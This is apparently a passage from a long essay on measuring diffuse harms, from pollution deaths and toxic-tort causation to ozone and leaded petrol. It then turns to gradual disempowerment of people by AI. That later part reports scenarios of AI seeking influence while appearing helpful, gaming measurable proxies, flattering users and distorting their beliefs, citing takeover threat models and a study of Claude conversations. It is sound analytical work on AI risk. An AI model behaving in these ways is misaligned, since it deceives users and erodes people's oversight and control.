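The gap between the two death tolls is so large that Young and Hsiang at first suspected a mistake in their calculations. To check, they randomly shuffled the storms among dates and states, and found that these false storms had no effect on deaths. The published range reflects only differences between versions of the model. The estimate of 37 per 100,000 also has a standard error of about 12, so the true effect could plausibly be a third as large, which would still be about a hundred times the official toll. The results also imply that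 storms contribute to a quarter of infant deaths, a surprising claim that other researchers should check with different data.

Americans became better at surviving heat over the same period, probably because they bought air conditioners, but Young and Hsiang found no sign that storms became less deadly. They suggest that people could not adapt because they did not know about the deaths.

Air pollution doesn't strike on a particular date, as a hurricane does, so researchers estimate its death toll from how much pollution people breathe and how much this raises their risk of various diseases. Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025* (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, about one in eight worldwide. Outdoor fine particles account for 4.9 million, smoke inside homes for 2.8 million and ozone for 470,000. These add up to slightly more than the total, presumably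 because some deaths fall into more than one group. Our World in Data's *Deaths from air pollution* (2026) explains that such figures come from models, so the individual people who died are not identified.

Such estimates can show whether a problem is getting better, but they don't make anyone act. World Health Organization data from June 2026 show that fine-particle levels fell worldwide until 2020 and have hardly changed since (DevelopmentAid, *New SDG data shows stalled progress on air pollution and health*, 2026).

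### Why every claimant can lose

Someone who sues a polluter for an illness has to prove that the pollution caused that particular illness. In American civil cases the standard is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%. Suppose a chemical raises the risk of a cancer by half. In a town that would otherwise have had 100 cases, there are now 150. The *relative risk*, or the risk with exposure divided by the risk without it, is 1.5, and

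probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk = (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 33%

Each of the 150 patients can show only a 33% chance that the chemical caused their cancer. All of them can therefore lose in court and receive no compensation, even though the chemical caused 50 of the cancers, as an epidemiologist's count would show.

The rule can also be unfair to the company. If the relative risk is 2.1, there are 210 cases and the chemical caused 110 of them. Each patient has a 52% chance of being one of the 110, so all 210 can win. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual for American judges, notes that some commentators have criticised this all-or-nothing approach. A court could instead award each of the 150 patients in the earlier example a third of the full damages. The company would then pay the right total, but 100 people would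 receive money for cancers it did not cause, and the 50 real victims would get too little.

The formula depends on several assumptions, which Green and colleagues set out:

- The studies have found a real cause and measured its effect accurately.
- The patient resembles the people in the studies, both in the dose they received and in their other risks.
- The chemical creates new cases and does not just bring forward cases that would have happened later.
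- The chemical acts independently of other causes. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about tenfold and asbestos about fivefold, but together they raise it 50 to 60 times, so neither figure alone works for a smoker who handled asbestos.
- The chemical does not protect some people from the disease, or kill them in another way before they can develop it.

The assumption about timing often fails for chronic diseases. Suppose 100 people would all develop heart disease at 75, and pollution causes them to develop it at 70. The number of people who ever get the disease hasn't changed, so a study of lifetime risk would find a relative risk of 1 and the formula would give a probability of zero. But each person lost five healthy years because of the pollution. Courts count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*.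 *Epidemiological evidence in law* therefore treats the formula's answer as a minimum, provided the patient is typical of the people studied. A probability of 33% does not show that the chemical probably played no part.

Evidence about an individual can also raise the probability that the chemical caused their cancer. Suppose an inherited gene causes half of the 100 cancers that the town would have had anyway, and a test shows that one patient does not carry it. That patient is one of 100 people, 50 with cancer caused by the chemical and 50 with cancer from other causes. The probability is now 50%, so a relative risk slightly above 1.5 would be enough to win.

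### Asbestos and diseases with one cause

For a few diseases, the diagnosis alone is almost enough to establish the cause. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, does not occur without asbestos, so a patient who has it doesn't need the formula to show what caused it. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, is almost as closely tied to asbestos.

Mesothelioma can appear decades after exposure to asbestos, so patients who worked for several employers may not know whose asbestos made them ill. In 2002 Britain's highest court decided that such a worker could win against any employer who had wrongly and materially increased the risk. The court applied this rule in 2011 to a woman whose exposure at a factory had raised her risk by only 18%. Her family won, although that increase implies a probability of about 15% that the factory's asbestos caused her illness. The judges made this exception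 to the usual rule because otherwise hardly any of these patients could succeed.

Ovarian cancer is not distinctive in this way. Tens of thousands of American women blame theirs on asbestos in Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder. The company denies that the powder contained asbestos or causes cancer. In March 2025 a bankruptcy judge in Texas rejected the company's plan to settle these claims for about $9 billion, partly because of problems with how claimants voted on it. The claims went back to the ordinary courts, where the women have to prove what caused their illness.

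### Tobacco in South Korea and Canada

South Korea's public health insurer tried to avoid the problem by carefully choosing which patients to include in its lawsuit. It sued three tobacco groups for 53.3 billion won ($36.5 million), the cost of treating 3,465 people with cancers of the lung or larynx. According to the Seoul High Court's *2020NA2047374 Claim for Damages* (2026), each had smoked the equivalent of at least a pack a day for twenty years. Some had small cell lung cancer, which is virtually always caused by smoking, so for those patients the formula would give a probability far above 50%.

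The Examination's *Tobacco companies win — again — in South Korean lawsuit over costs* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the claim in January 2026, holding that a link across a population was not enough to show what had caused any individual's illness. Some of the patients had worked with asbestos or been exposed to Agent Orange, which is a reason to examine individual cases but hardly to doubt all 3,465. The court also held that the insurer had paid because the law required it to, so better evidence about causes might not have won the case. The insurer said it would appeal.

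Since the late 1990s, when American states won large settlements, at least 60 governments in 21 other countries have sued tobacco companies over medical costs. The Examination found that Canada's provinces and territories are the main exception to a long run of failures. Starting with British Columbia in 2000, the provinces had passed laws that let governments sue for the cost of treating a whole population and prove causation with statistics, without identifying any patient. In March 2025 a court approved a settlement worth C$32.5 billion, most of it for the provinces and territories. The new laws may not fully explain the settlement, because smokers in Quebec had also won a huge judgment that pushed the companies into creditor protection.

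### PFAS and claims about water

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that make products resist water, grease and stains and hardly break down in nature. In West Virginia, residents sued DuPont because PFOA, one of these chemicals, had got into their drinking water from a factory. Under a settlement in the mid-2000s, both sides let three epidemiologists decide which diseases PFOA could cause. Drawing partly on a health survey of about 69,000 people, the panel found probable links with six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont could not dispute those links when residents sued, but each resident still had to show that PFOA had caused their own illness. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims.

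Water suppliers have an easier case because they can sue over the contamination itself. They can prove it with a laboratory test and show their loss with a bill for filters. In 2023, the manufacturer 3M agreed to pay American water systems at least $10.3 billion. In August 2025, DuPont, Chemours and Corteva agreed to a settlement with New Jersey worth up to $2 billion. However, money for filters doesn't help people who are already ill.

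In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency added a threshold by limiting PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, to four parts per trillion each in drinking water, so a supplier either passes or fails. In May 2025 the agency said it would keep both limits but planned to delay the deadline for meeting them from 2029 to 2031. As with the lake, people may read too much into the cut-off, since water just below the limit is hardly safer than water just above it.

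### Climate change and shares of responsibility

Climate change has billions of contributors, which makes it hard to hold any one of them liable in court. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, therefore sued the German energy company RWE for only 0.47% of the cost of protecting his town from a swollen glacial lake, the same as RWE's estimated share of the world's industrial emissions. In May 2025 a court in Hamm dismissed his case because the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years was about 1%. The judges also said that a large emitter could in principle be liable for its share of such costs, which may help someone whose house is in greater danger.

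More than two dozen state and local governments in the United States have sued oil and gas producers over climate change (Clark, *Climate science removed from judicial manual after GOP complaints*, 2026). The 2025 edition of a science manual for judges included a chapter on climate science for the first time. The judiciary's research office removed the chapter in February 2026 after Republican attorneys general objected (Bloomberg Government, *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash*, 2026). The National Academy of Sciences later took down its own copy pending a review (Scientific American, *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual*, 2026).

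In Radio Free's *Under GOP Pressure, Federal Agency Pulls Climate Change Chapter From Official Manual* (2026), Jessica Wentz, who co-wrote the chapter, said that the major lawsuits she knew of concerned companies' responsibility and did not dispute the science of warming. Judges may still have to decide how much human emissions contributed to a particular flood or heatwave, and the chapter covered the research on that question.

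### Ozone and leaded petrol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, so its loss would cause skin cancers decades later.

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic base was about a third thinner than in earlier decades. People soon called this the "ozone hole", although it is not literally a hole. Scientists draw its edge where ozone falls below 220 Dobson units, a measure of its thickness, so maps of the hole, like the lake record, show where a threshold has been crossed. The maps gave a fairer impression of speed than the lake record does, because most of the Antarctic loss had happened within about ten years.

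Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. They later strengthened the treaty, which has ended about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it controls. DuPont, the largest producer, could make substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and later paid poorer countries to switch. Even so, scientists don't expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level until around 2066.

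Leaded petrol for cars took almost a century to phase out. Companies began adding lead in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. Several workers died of lead poisoning the next year and newspapers reported the deaths widely, but sales soon resumed. In the 1970s American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to meet smog rules. Lead ruins the converters, so the carmakers needed unleaded petrol. Government surveys found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in the lead sold in petrol. That evidence helped regulators justify stricter limits. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

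| Harm | Measurable indicator | Substitute | Producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Thickness of the ozone layer | Other gases | A small number of chemical companies |
| Leaded petrol | Lead in blood | Unleaded petrol | A handful of makers of the additive |
| Asbestos | Distinctive diseases | Available for most uses | Mines in a few countries |
| PFAS | Levels in blood and water | Available for some uses | Few makers, but thousands of firms that use them |
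| Climate change | Carbon dioxide and temperature | Available for many uses | A few large fuel producers, but billions of users |

Leaded petrol and CFCs, which were both phased out, had a measurable indicator of harm, a substitute and few producers. These conditions were not enough to end the use of asbestos, which Russia, China and Kazakhstan still mine. One difference may be how quickly the indicator responds. Lead in people's blood fell within four years, so politicians could show results by the next election, while mesothelioma goes on killing people for decades after a ban. Powerful companies also stood to gain from the phase-outs, since carmakers needed unleaded petrol and DuPont could sell new refrigerants.

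Scientists have measured carbon dioxide continuously on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa since 1958, so a lack of data can't explain why governments have been slow to cut emissions. Missing data could be a larger obstacle to action on harms that have no agreed unit of measurement, such as a gradual loss of political influence.

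## How AI could gradually take influence away from people

People can lose their say over how they live without any change that a laboratory could detect. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen to humanity as a whole. They use the term *gradual disempowerment* for people's loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation step by step. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone planning it, whereas warnings about AI usually describe a sudden takeover by a powerful system that turns against its makers.

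### The argument step by step

The reasoning has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, shopping or going on strike, and partly because none of them can run without human work, thought and cooperation.
2. AI systems will be able to supply better or cheaper substitutes for most of what people contribute.
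3. Companies and governments that use the substitutes will outcompete those that don't.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to respond to them.
5. People who lose influence over one institution will find it harder to defend their influence over the others.
6. If this continues, people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and might never regain that ability.

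The most original claim, in step 1, is that institutions serve people because they depend on people. A dictator who orders soldiers to fire on their own families risks a mutiny. The soldiers have this influence because the dictator can't rule without them, not because a constitution grants it, and they would lose it if the dictator had an army of machines. Such influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

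Step 4 is the most open to dispute. An institution may keep serving people it doesn't need. Pension funds, for example, serve retired workers because the law requires them to. The argument therefore depends on whether such laws would survive once most people had little bargaining power.

### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of national output for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to show how the two are connected. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody pays for their work. If AI does the work instead, wages fall, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

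Competition makes it hard for companies to keep people in control, because a company in which a manager checks every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI choose its suppliers and set its prices. Expectations can also speed up the shift to AI. If students think AI will soon do all accounting, fewer will train as accountants, and companies will then find it harder to hire a human accountant even if they want to.

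People could lose influence over the economy while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. Suppose people control all spending at first, and then their income doubles while the economy grows tenfold. They would then control a fifth of spending. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

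Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so an ideology that killed all its followers would die with them. This limits how harmful a lasting ideology can be. AI systems that write, share and respond to ideas could remove this limit. An early and mostly harmless example of culture spreading partly through machines is "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and people later found that unrelated AI models could easily adopt the same character.

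AI could also weaken culture by making learning seem pointless. In a model by researchers at MIT, people who get very accurate answers from AI put less effort into learning for themselves, and so add less to shared knowledge. The model's society benefits from moderately accurate AI, but when AI is very accurate, the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit.

States rely on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. An official can bend a cruel rule, and police officers can refuse to break up a protest. AI could do their jobs without refusing and help a government spot a protest before it starts. Gomes (2026) modelled governments that invest in digital surveillance to stay in power. In the model, deeply autocratic governments could coexist with rapid AI progress if their surveillance worked well. If it worked badly, harsher rule coincided with falling output and a decline in AI technology.

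When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in the others too. A company that earns more by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying against limits on automation, and on advertising that makes automation seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues note that the tobacco industry influenced both governments and culture in this way. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If voters ask the state to restrain harmful AI-made content, they give the state more power over what they read.

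### A state that lives on AI firms

In developed countries, taxes on labour provide nearly half of government revenue, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. Suppose five equally large AI firms replace most of the workers in such a country. The figures below are invented and ignore the sales taxes that workers pay.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
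| Taxes on wages | 50 | 10 |
| Taxes on AI firms | 0 | 150 |
| Other taxes | 50 | 40 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 200 |
| Share of revenue lost if half of all taxed wages disappear | 25% | 2.5% |
| Share of revenue lost if one AI firm leaves | None | 15% |

The government now has twice as much money and could pay everyone a generous allowance. But one AI firm can threaten it with six times the loss that half the remaining workforce can. An allowance would replace people's lost wages but not their bargaining power, because the government would provide their income and hardly depend on them. People would still have their votes, so the example shows the loss of only one kind of influence.

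Countries that live on oil, which political scientists call *rentier states*, offer a rough comparison. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, adds that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, which is a better example of a prosperous population with little say over its government. Norway also has great oil wealth and is a strong democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, so we can't infer from it what would happen if wages disappeared.

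Many countries might receive none of the AI revenue. In the model from *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the lasting profits from AI go to foreign owners as licence fees. Taxes on company profits, robots or computing largely miss these fees, but a tax collected where the customers are can reach them. A country that imported its AI and taxed it badly would lose wage tax revenue without replacing it. Its government would still need its remaining taxpayers, but it would have less money to spend on them and more reason to please foreign firms.

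### Gradual loss or eventual collapse

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline. He argued that AI will be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that aren't. A police force, for example, can more easily use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. At first people notice such problems and correct them. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to correct, and the police may lower the figures by suppressing complaints. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

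In Christiano's account, AI pursues a poor substitute for what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its user asked, because the users would be competing companies and governments. Christiano also described a more violent ending, in which some AI systems seek influence for themselves while appearing helpful. A war or cyberattack then sets off a series of failures that people can't recover from.

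In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. She calls a risk *decisive* if the catastrophe comes from one abrupt, enormous event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, and *accumulative* if smaller harms weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse. She imagines a 2040 in which fake videos have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

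Gradual disempowerment, like accumulative risk, builds up from small changes. But accumulative risk, as Kasirzadeh describes it, ends in a collapse that people would notice, even if too late. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that might never collapse. Its shops could stay full and its elections could take place on schedule, while the election results mattered less and less.

### Owners and voters

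In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic argues that people might keep control however much work they hand over to AI systems, because those systems do not own companies or vote. If AI systems earn no wages, the income they produce goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages and give the money to citizens. The critic expects a few people to gain extreme power, and considers this about ten times as likely as all of humanity losing power to AI that is technically under control.

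The usual reply is that a legal right protects people only as far as someone is willing to enforce it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compares future owners and voters to kings, who once had absolute power and became figureheads. The comparison shows that legal authority can become empty, but it also supports the other side, because English kings lost their power in open conflict. Their opponents beheaded Charles I in 1649 and drove out James II in 1688.

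The critic's objection is a good reason to doubt that every human being would lose influence, but it is less reassuring for most people, who own little capital. Someone who has lost both a wage and a say in government is in much the same position whether an AI system or a billionaire now holds that power. The remedies differ, however, because people who hold too much power can face taxes, elections and courts.

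### Honest AI advisers

The same critic argues that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, would warn its users if they were about to lose control. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful countries, and the critic thinks that with honest and very capable AI advisers, they should be able to see the danger and agree to avoid it.

But a warning doesn't stop people from competing. Governments have had clear scientific reports on climate change for decades and still find it hard to agree on emissions cuts. A leader might believe the warning but expect a rival to take advantage of anyone who slowed down first. Ordinary people might have AI advisers too, but a free assistant on a phone may be no match for the thousands of systems that a government or company can run.

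People may also prefer advisers who don't warn them. The critic takes this possibility seriously, imagining about twenty AI companies selling products that flatter their users and play down the risks, while honest products lose customers. There is a little evidence for the first half of this scenario. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, users asked for word-for-word scripts of romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged.

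Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could badly distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they approved of those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work for Anthropic, don't know why, and note that the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. The study measures what might happen to individuals after a conversation, so it can't show whether institutions are becoming less responsive.

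Some writers are much more pessimistic than the critic. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats the loss of human control as the default outcome, even if developers succeed in making AI do what its users want. Neither this estimate nor the critic's is based on measurements.

People don't always lose influence when they hand decisions to AI. A patient who follows a doctor's advice can still change doctors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By this test, a city that lets AI run its buses isn't permanently disempowered as long as the council can cancel the contract and somebody still knows how to run buses.

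### Earlier machines and earlier protests

Looms, tractors and computers replaced a great deal of human work, yet people in industrial countries gained political influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from those machines, which did narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. AI can increasingly do both, so displaced workers may have no better job to move to.

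This reply works only if AI can do nearly everything. If some essential tasks still need people, those who do them can bargain. Rising wages would not show that this bargaining power will last. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. For years, a country on this path would look like one where automation was helping workers, as it did in the past.

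Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh treat the public as onlookers and include many processes that speed up the loss of influence but hardly any that slow it down. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects similar conflicts over AI, perhaps with better-organised protesters, since many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals. He also expects different countries to take different paths, which makes it less likely that people will lose influence uniformly across the world.

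Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, but they think AI-equipped police could prevent it. That answers Jedlička only for a late stage, when such police exist. Before then, workers can still strike, which hurts employers who need them. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, when people have lost the least and may have less reason to resist.

### Counting who decides

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a more exact method in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research institute RAND. They examine the size of the smallest *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree, and whether these coalitions contain people or AI systems.

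For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members can win, so there are ten possible winning groups of three.

| AI members | Winning groups of three with only people | Winning groups of three with only AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

When an AI replaces one person on a five-member committee that decides by majority, the number of people falls by a fifth, but the number of three-person majorities that people can form without AI falls by 60%, from ten to four. After the third replacement, the AI members can outvote the people.

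AI can also gain influence without having a vote in the decision. If it reduces 300 job applicants to a shortlist of three, people make the final choice, but AI has already rejected the other 297. Moon and Boudreaux call this *agenda control*. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux also suggests recording how often people overrule an AI recommendation. A low rate would be hard to interpret, because people may have stopped thinking or the advice may usually be right. In June 2026 the two researchers were still developing "agency audits" to apply these ideas to new AI models.

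Another approach starts with one person. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index that can be written in words as

disempowerment = what a person could have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve with an AI adviser

Both amounts depend on the person's initial goals. If good advice helps someone achieve more, the index is negative. The index does not cover cases where the adviser gradually changes what the person wants.

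Counting how many people use AI is easier than measuring their influence, but the count is a poor guide to whether they have lost any. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a programmer who lets AI write all their code has not necessarily lost any power, and may be able to build things they couldn't before.

### Comparison with slow violence

Gradual disempowerment has some of the features by which Nixon defines slow violence, but not all of them.

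| Nixon's condition | Does gradual disempowerment meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Yes | People hand over one task or decision at a time |
| Delayed | Probably not in Nixon's sense | It may take years, so those who hand over decisions may live with the results |
| Dispersed | Yes | The changes happen in many companies, offices and countries |
| Attritional | Yes, for influence | Many small losses add up without a decisive blow, but they need not wear down anyone's body |
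| Out of sight | Unknown | Companies often announce that they are using AI, but agenda control is hard to see |
| Not viewed as violence | Yes, but perhaps rightly | It need not injure anyone |

Unlike the contamination at Bien Hoa, a change in who makes decisions could be complete within one working life. Most adults would remember how things used to be, but they still might not notice the change, because people can get used to new conditions within a few years.

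The last condition is met, but in a way that weakens the comparison. If people lose influence but stay healthy and well fed, they have no injury that others could fail to recognise as violence. Coady and Finlay would not call this violence, and Harris probably wouldn't either. Galtung might, if the loss was avoidable. *Slow harm* is the safer term for relative disempowerment, though it still assumes that losing influence is bad for people who are otherwise doing well.

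Absolute disempowerment would be much closer to slow violence. If AI-run businesses outbid people for farmland and some of those people starved, they would suffer bodily harm that others could have prevented. But absolute disempowerment is a prediction about institutions that do not yet exist.

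## How convenience and rising living standards can hide a loss of power

Dioxin worsens the health of people who absorb it, but people who lose influence to AI could end up richer, healthier and less busy, and they would probably say their lives were going well. To judge whether they had lost anything important, we need to assess their power separately from their welfare.

*Welfare* is how well someone's life goes, including their income, health and leisure. *Personal control* is how much they can decide the course of their own life. *Collective influence* is how much people can change the decisions that bind everyone, such as laws and taxes, if enough of them want to. An American banker in London may have plenty of welfare and personal control but can't vote in a British general election. A poor farmer in a democracy can vote but may not be able to afford a doctor.

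### A town that gets richer

Imagine a town that hands most of its work and administration to AI systems over twenty years. The figures below are invented.

| | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Free hours per week | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Major personal decisions, out of 20, that residents make themselves | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| Public decisions, out of 100, that officials would change if most residents objected | 60 | 30 | 5 |

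Welfare rises throughout. Personal control rises at first, because people with more money and time have more choices, then falls as AI systems begin to decide who gets a loan or a school place. Collective influence falls by more than 90%.

Residents notice the extra income every month, but they find out how much influence they have only when they object to a decision. As long as the council's decisions suit them, they can't tell whether they could reverse one. If most of them object only once in ten years, they could lose their influence years before they notice.

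### Guardians instead of tyrants

The French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville described something similar in *Democracy in America* in 1840. Roman emperors, he wrote, could take a man's property or life, but they did this to relatively few people and left most everyday matters alone. He thought modern democracies had more to fear from "an immense and tutelary power" whose rulers would act as guardians, providing for people's security, managing their main concerns and keeping them in permanent childhood. He could not find a name for this condition, because "despotism" and "tyranny" suggested something harsher.

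Tocqueville did not think elections would cure this loss of power. He expected citizens to console themselves with the thought that they had chosen their own guardians, then go back to obeying them. He considered an elected government far better than an unaccountable one, but argued that people who never manage small affairs lose the ability to judge large ones, so a loss of personal control eventually destroys collective influence too.

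This prediction has only limited historical support. The governments of Denmark and Sweden provide far more than any government did in 1840, yet more than 80% of their voters usually still turn out. Both countries also have the safeguards Tocqueville recommended, including strong associations, elected local bodies, independent courts and a free press. But their governments still need citizens to work and pay tax, and AI could reduce that need.

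### Preferences that adjust to what is available

Residents of the imaginary town might report that they don't miss having a say. The philosopher Jon Elster gave a reason to doubt such reports in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an *adaptive preference*, which is a preference formed by adjusting to limited options. When people's preferences form this way, their contentment is weak evidence of wellbeing or freedom. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, because the fox doesn't notice his tastes changing.

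He also distinguished adaptive preferences from preferences changed by learning. A woman who has tried city life and prefers her village will probably still prefer it if someone offers her a flat in the city, but the fox will want the grapes again once he can reach them. One way to test for an adaptive preference is therefore to restore the missing option and see whether people take it.

The economist Amartya Sen used the same idea to criticise measuring welfare by how satisfied people say they are. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows in Bengal were a particularly deprived group, and Sen thought they reported less illness because they had learned to expect little and not to complain.

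Unlike these widows, the townspeople have everything they need except a say. A resident who finds politics dull may have given up after years of objecting in vain, or may prefer to spend time on other things. Elster's test could help distinguish these cases. Without a test of this kind, a critic could dismiss any contented person as a victim of adaptation, whatever that person said.

### Living at someone's mercy

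The philosopher Philip Pettit locates the problem in the power others hold over people, rather than in people's own minds. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. Pettit thinks this slave is plainly unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment and nobody could make him answer for it. He therefore defines freedom as *non-domination* rather than the absence of interference. You are free in this sense when nobody has the power to interfere in your choices without having to take your interests into account. A law can therefore restrict people without dominating them, provided they can challenge and change it.

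Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older view of freedom as the absence of interference, reply that this view can explain most of what is wrong with the slave's position. The slave has to flatter the master and watch his moods, and so can't both speak bluntly and be sure of going unpunished. The dispute is about whether a power still matters if nobody will ever use it. Carter and Kramer see no loss of freedom if the master would never interfere, whatever the slave did.

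Pettit's account fits some kinds of disempowerment better than others. If a company or a government controls the AI that supports everyone, it is in the master's position. But Pettit thinks that only an agent, such as a person or an organisation, can dominate anyone. If competition has put decisions beyond everyone's control, people have lost influence, but on his account nobody dominates them.

### Comfort in The Machine Stops

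In *The Machine Stops*, the novelist E. M. Forster (1909) imagined a world where people live in comfort but depend on a Machine that runs everything. Vashti lives alone underground in a six-sided room, where buttons bring her food, music, medicine and hot baths. She knows several thousand people and talks to them through the Machine. Each of its workers understands only a small part of it, and there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole".

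When gasping sighs begin to spoil her music, Vashti complains to a committee, which promises to forward her complaint to another committee. After a while people stop minding the sighs, and then the mouldy fruit and the stinking bathwater. They protest in large numbers only when their beds fail to appear, because they can't get used to going without sleep. They calm down when the committee in charge of repairs admits that the repair system itself needs repairing. Eventually the Machine stops and the city dies.

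Elster's test works better for people who have lost an option than for people who never had it. Vashti has lived in the Machine since birth, so offering her a way out doesn't reveal a hidden wish to leave. Near the end of the story, the door of her room opens onto a tunnel that leads outwards, and she shrinks back.

Not everyone in Forster's story obeys voluntarily. The authorities kill babies who seem likely to grow strong, and they threaten to expel rule-breakers into air that will kill them. The machine's collapse also makes Forster's case easier, because any reader can see what is wrong with a machine that kills its users, and he doesn't have to explain what would be wrong with one that kept working forever.

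### Conversations that users liked

Sharma and colleagues searched conversations with Claude for losses of personal control. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects.

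The main sample came from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each conversation on a four-step scale, and in a validation set more than 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's. According to Anthropic, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and one in 6,000 to distort actions. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

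The risk depended heavily on the subject. Fewer than 1% of conversations about software had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle (the paper's figure; Anthropic's chart shows about 9.5%). There were also signs that the harm had happened in some conversations. In about one in 2,100, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about one in 5,600, the user seemed to regret something they had done, such as sending a message Claude had drafted. Some of these users expressed their regret by saying "it wasn't me".

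Users tended to rate conversations with disempowerment potential favorably, but ratings were mixed once the harm seemed to have happened. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they seemed to have acted on false beliefs. The low ratings are expected, because the researchers identified that group partly by its expressions of regret. But the users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs apparently had reason to complain and did not know it, so satisfaction can be a poor measure of control.

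The ratings come from people who chose to leave them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging reply. Training on human preferences also doesn't necessarily make this problem worse. The researchers had Claude generate 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies. For each, they generated up to 32 replies and chose the one scored highest by a model trained to rate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies.

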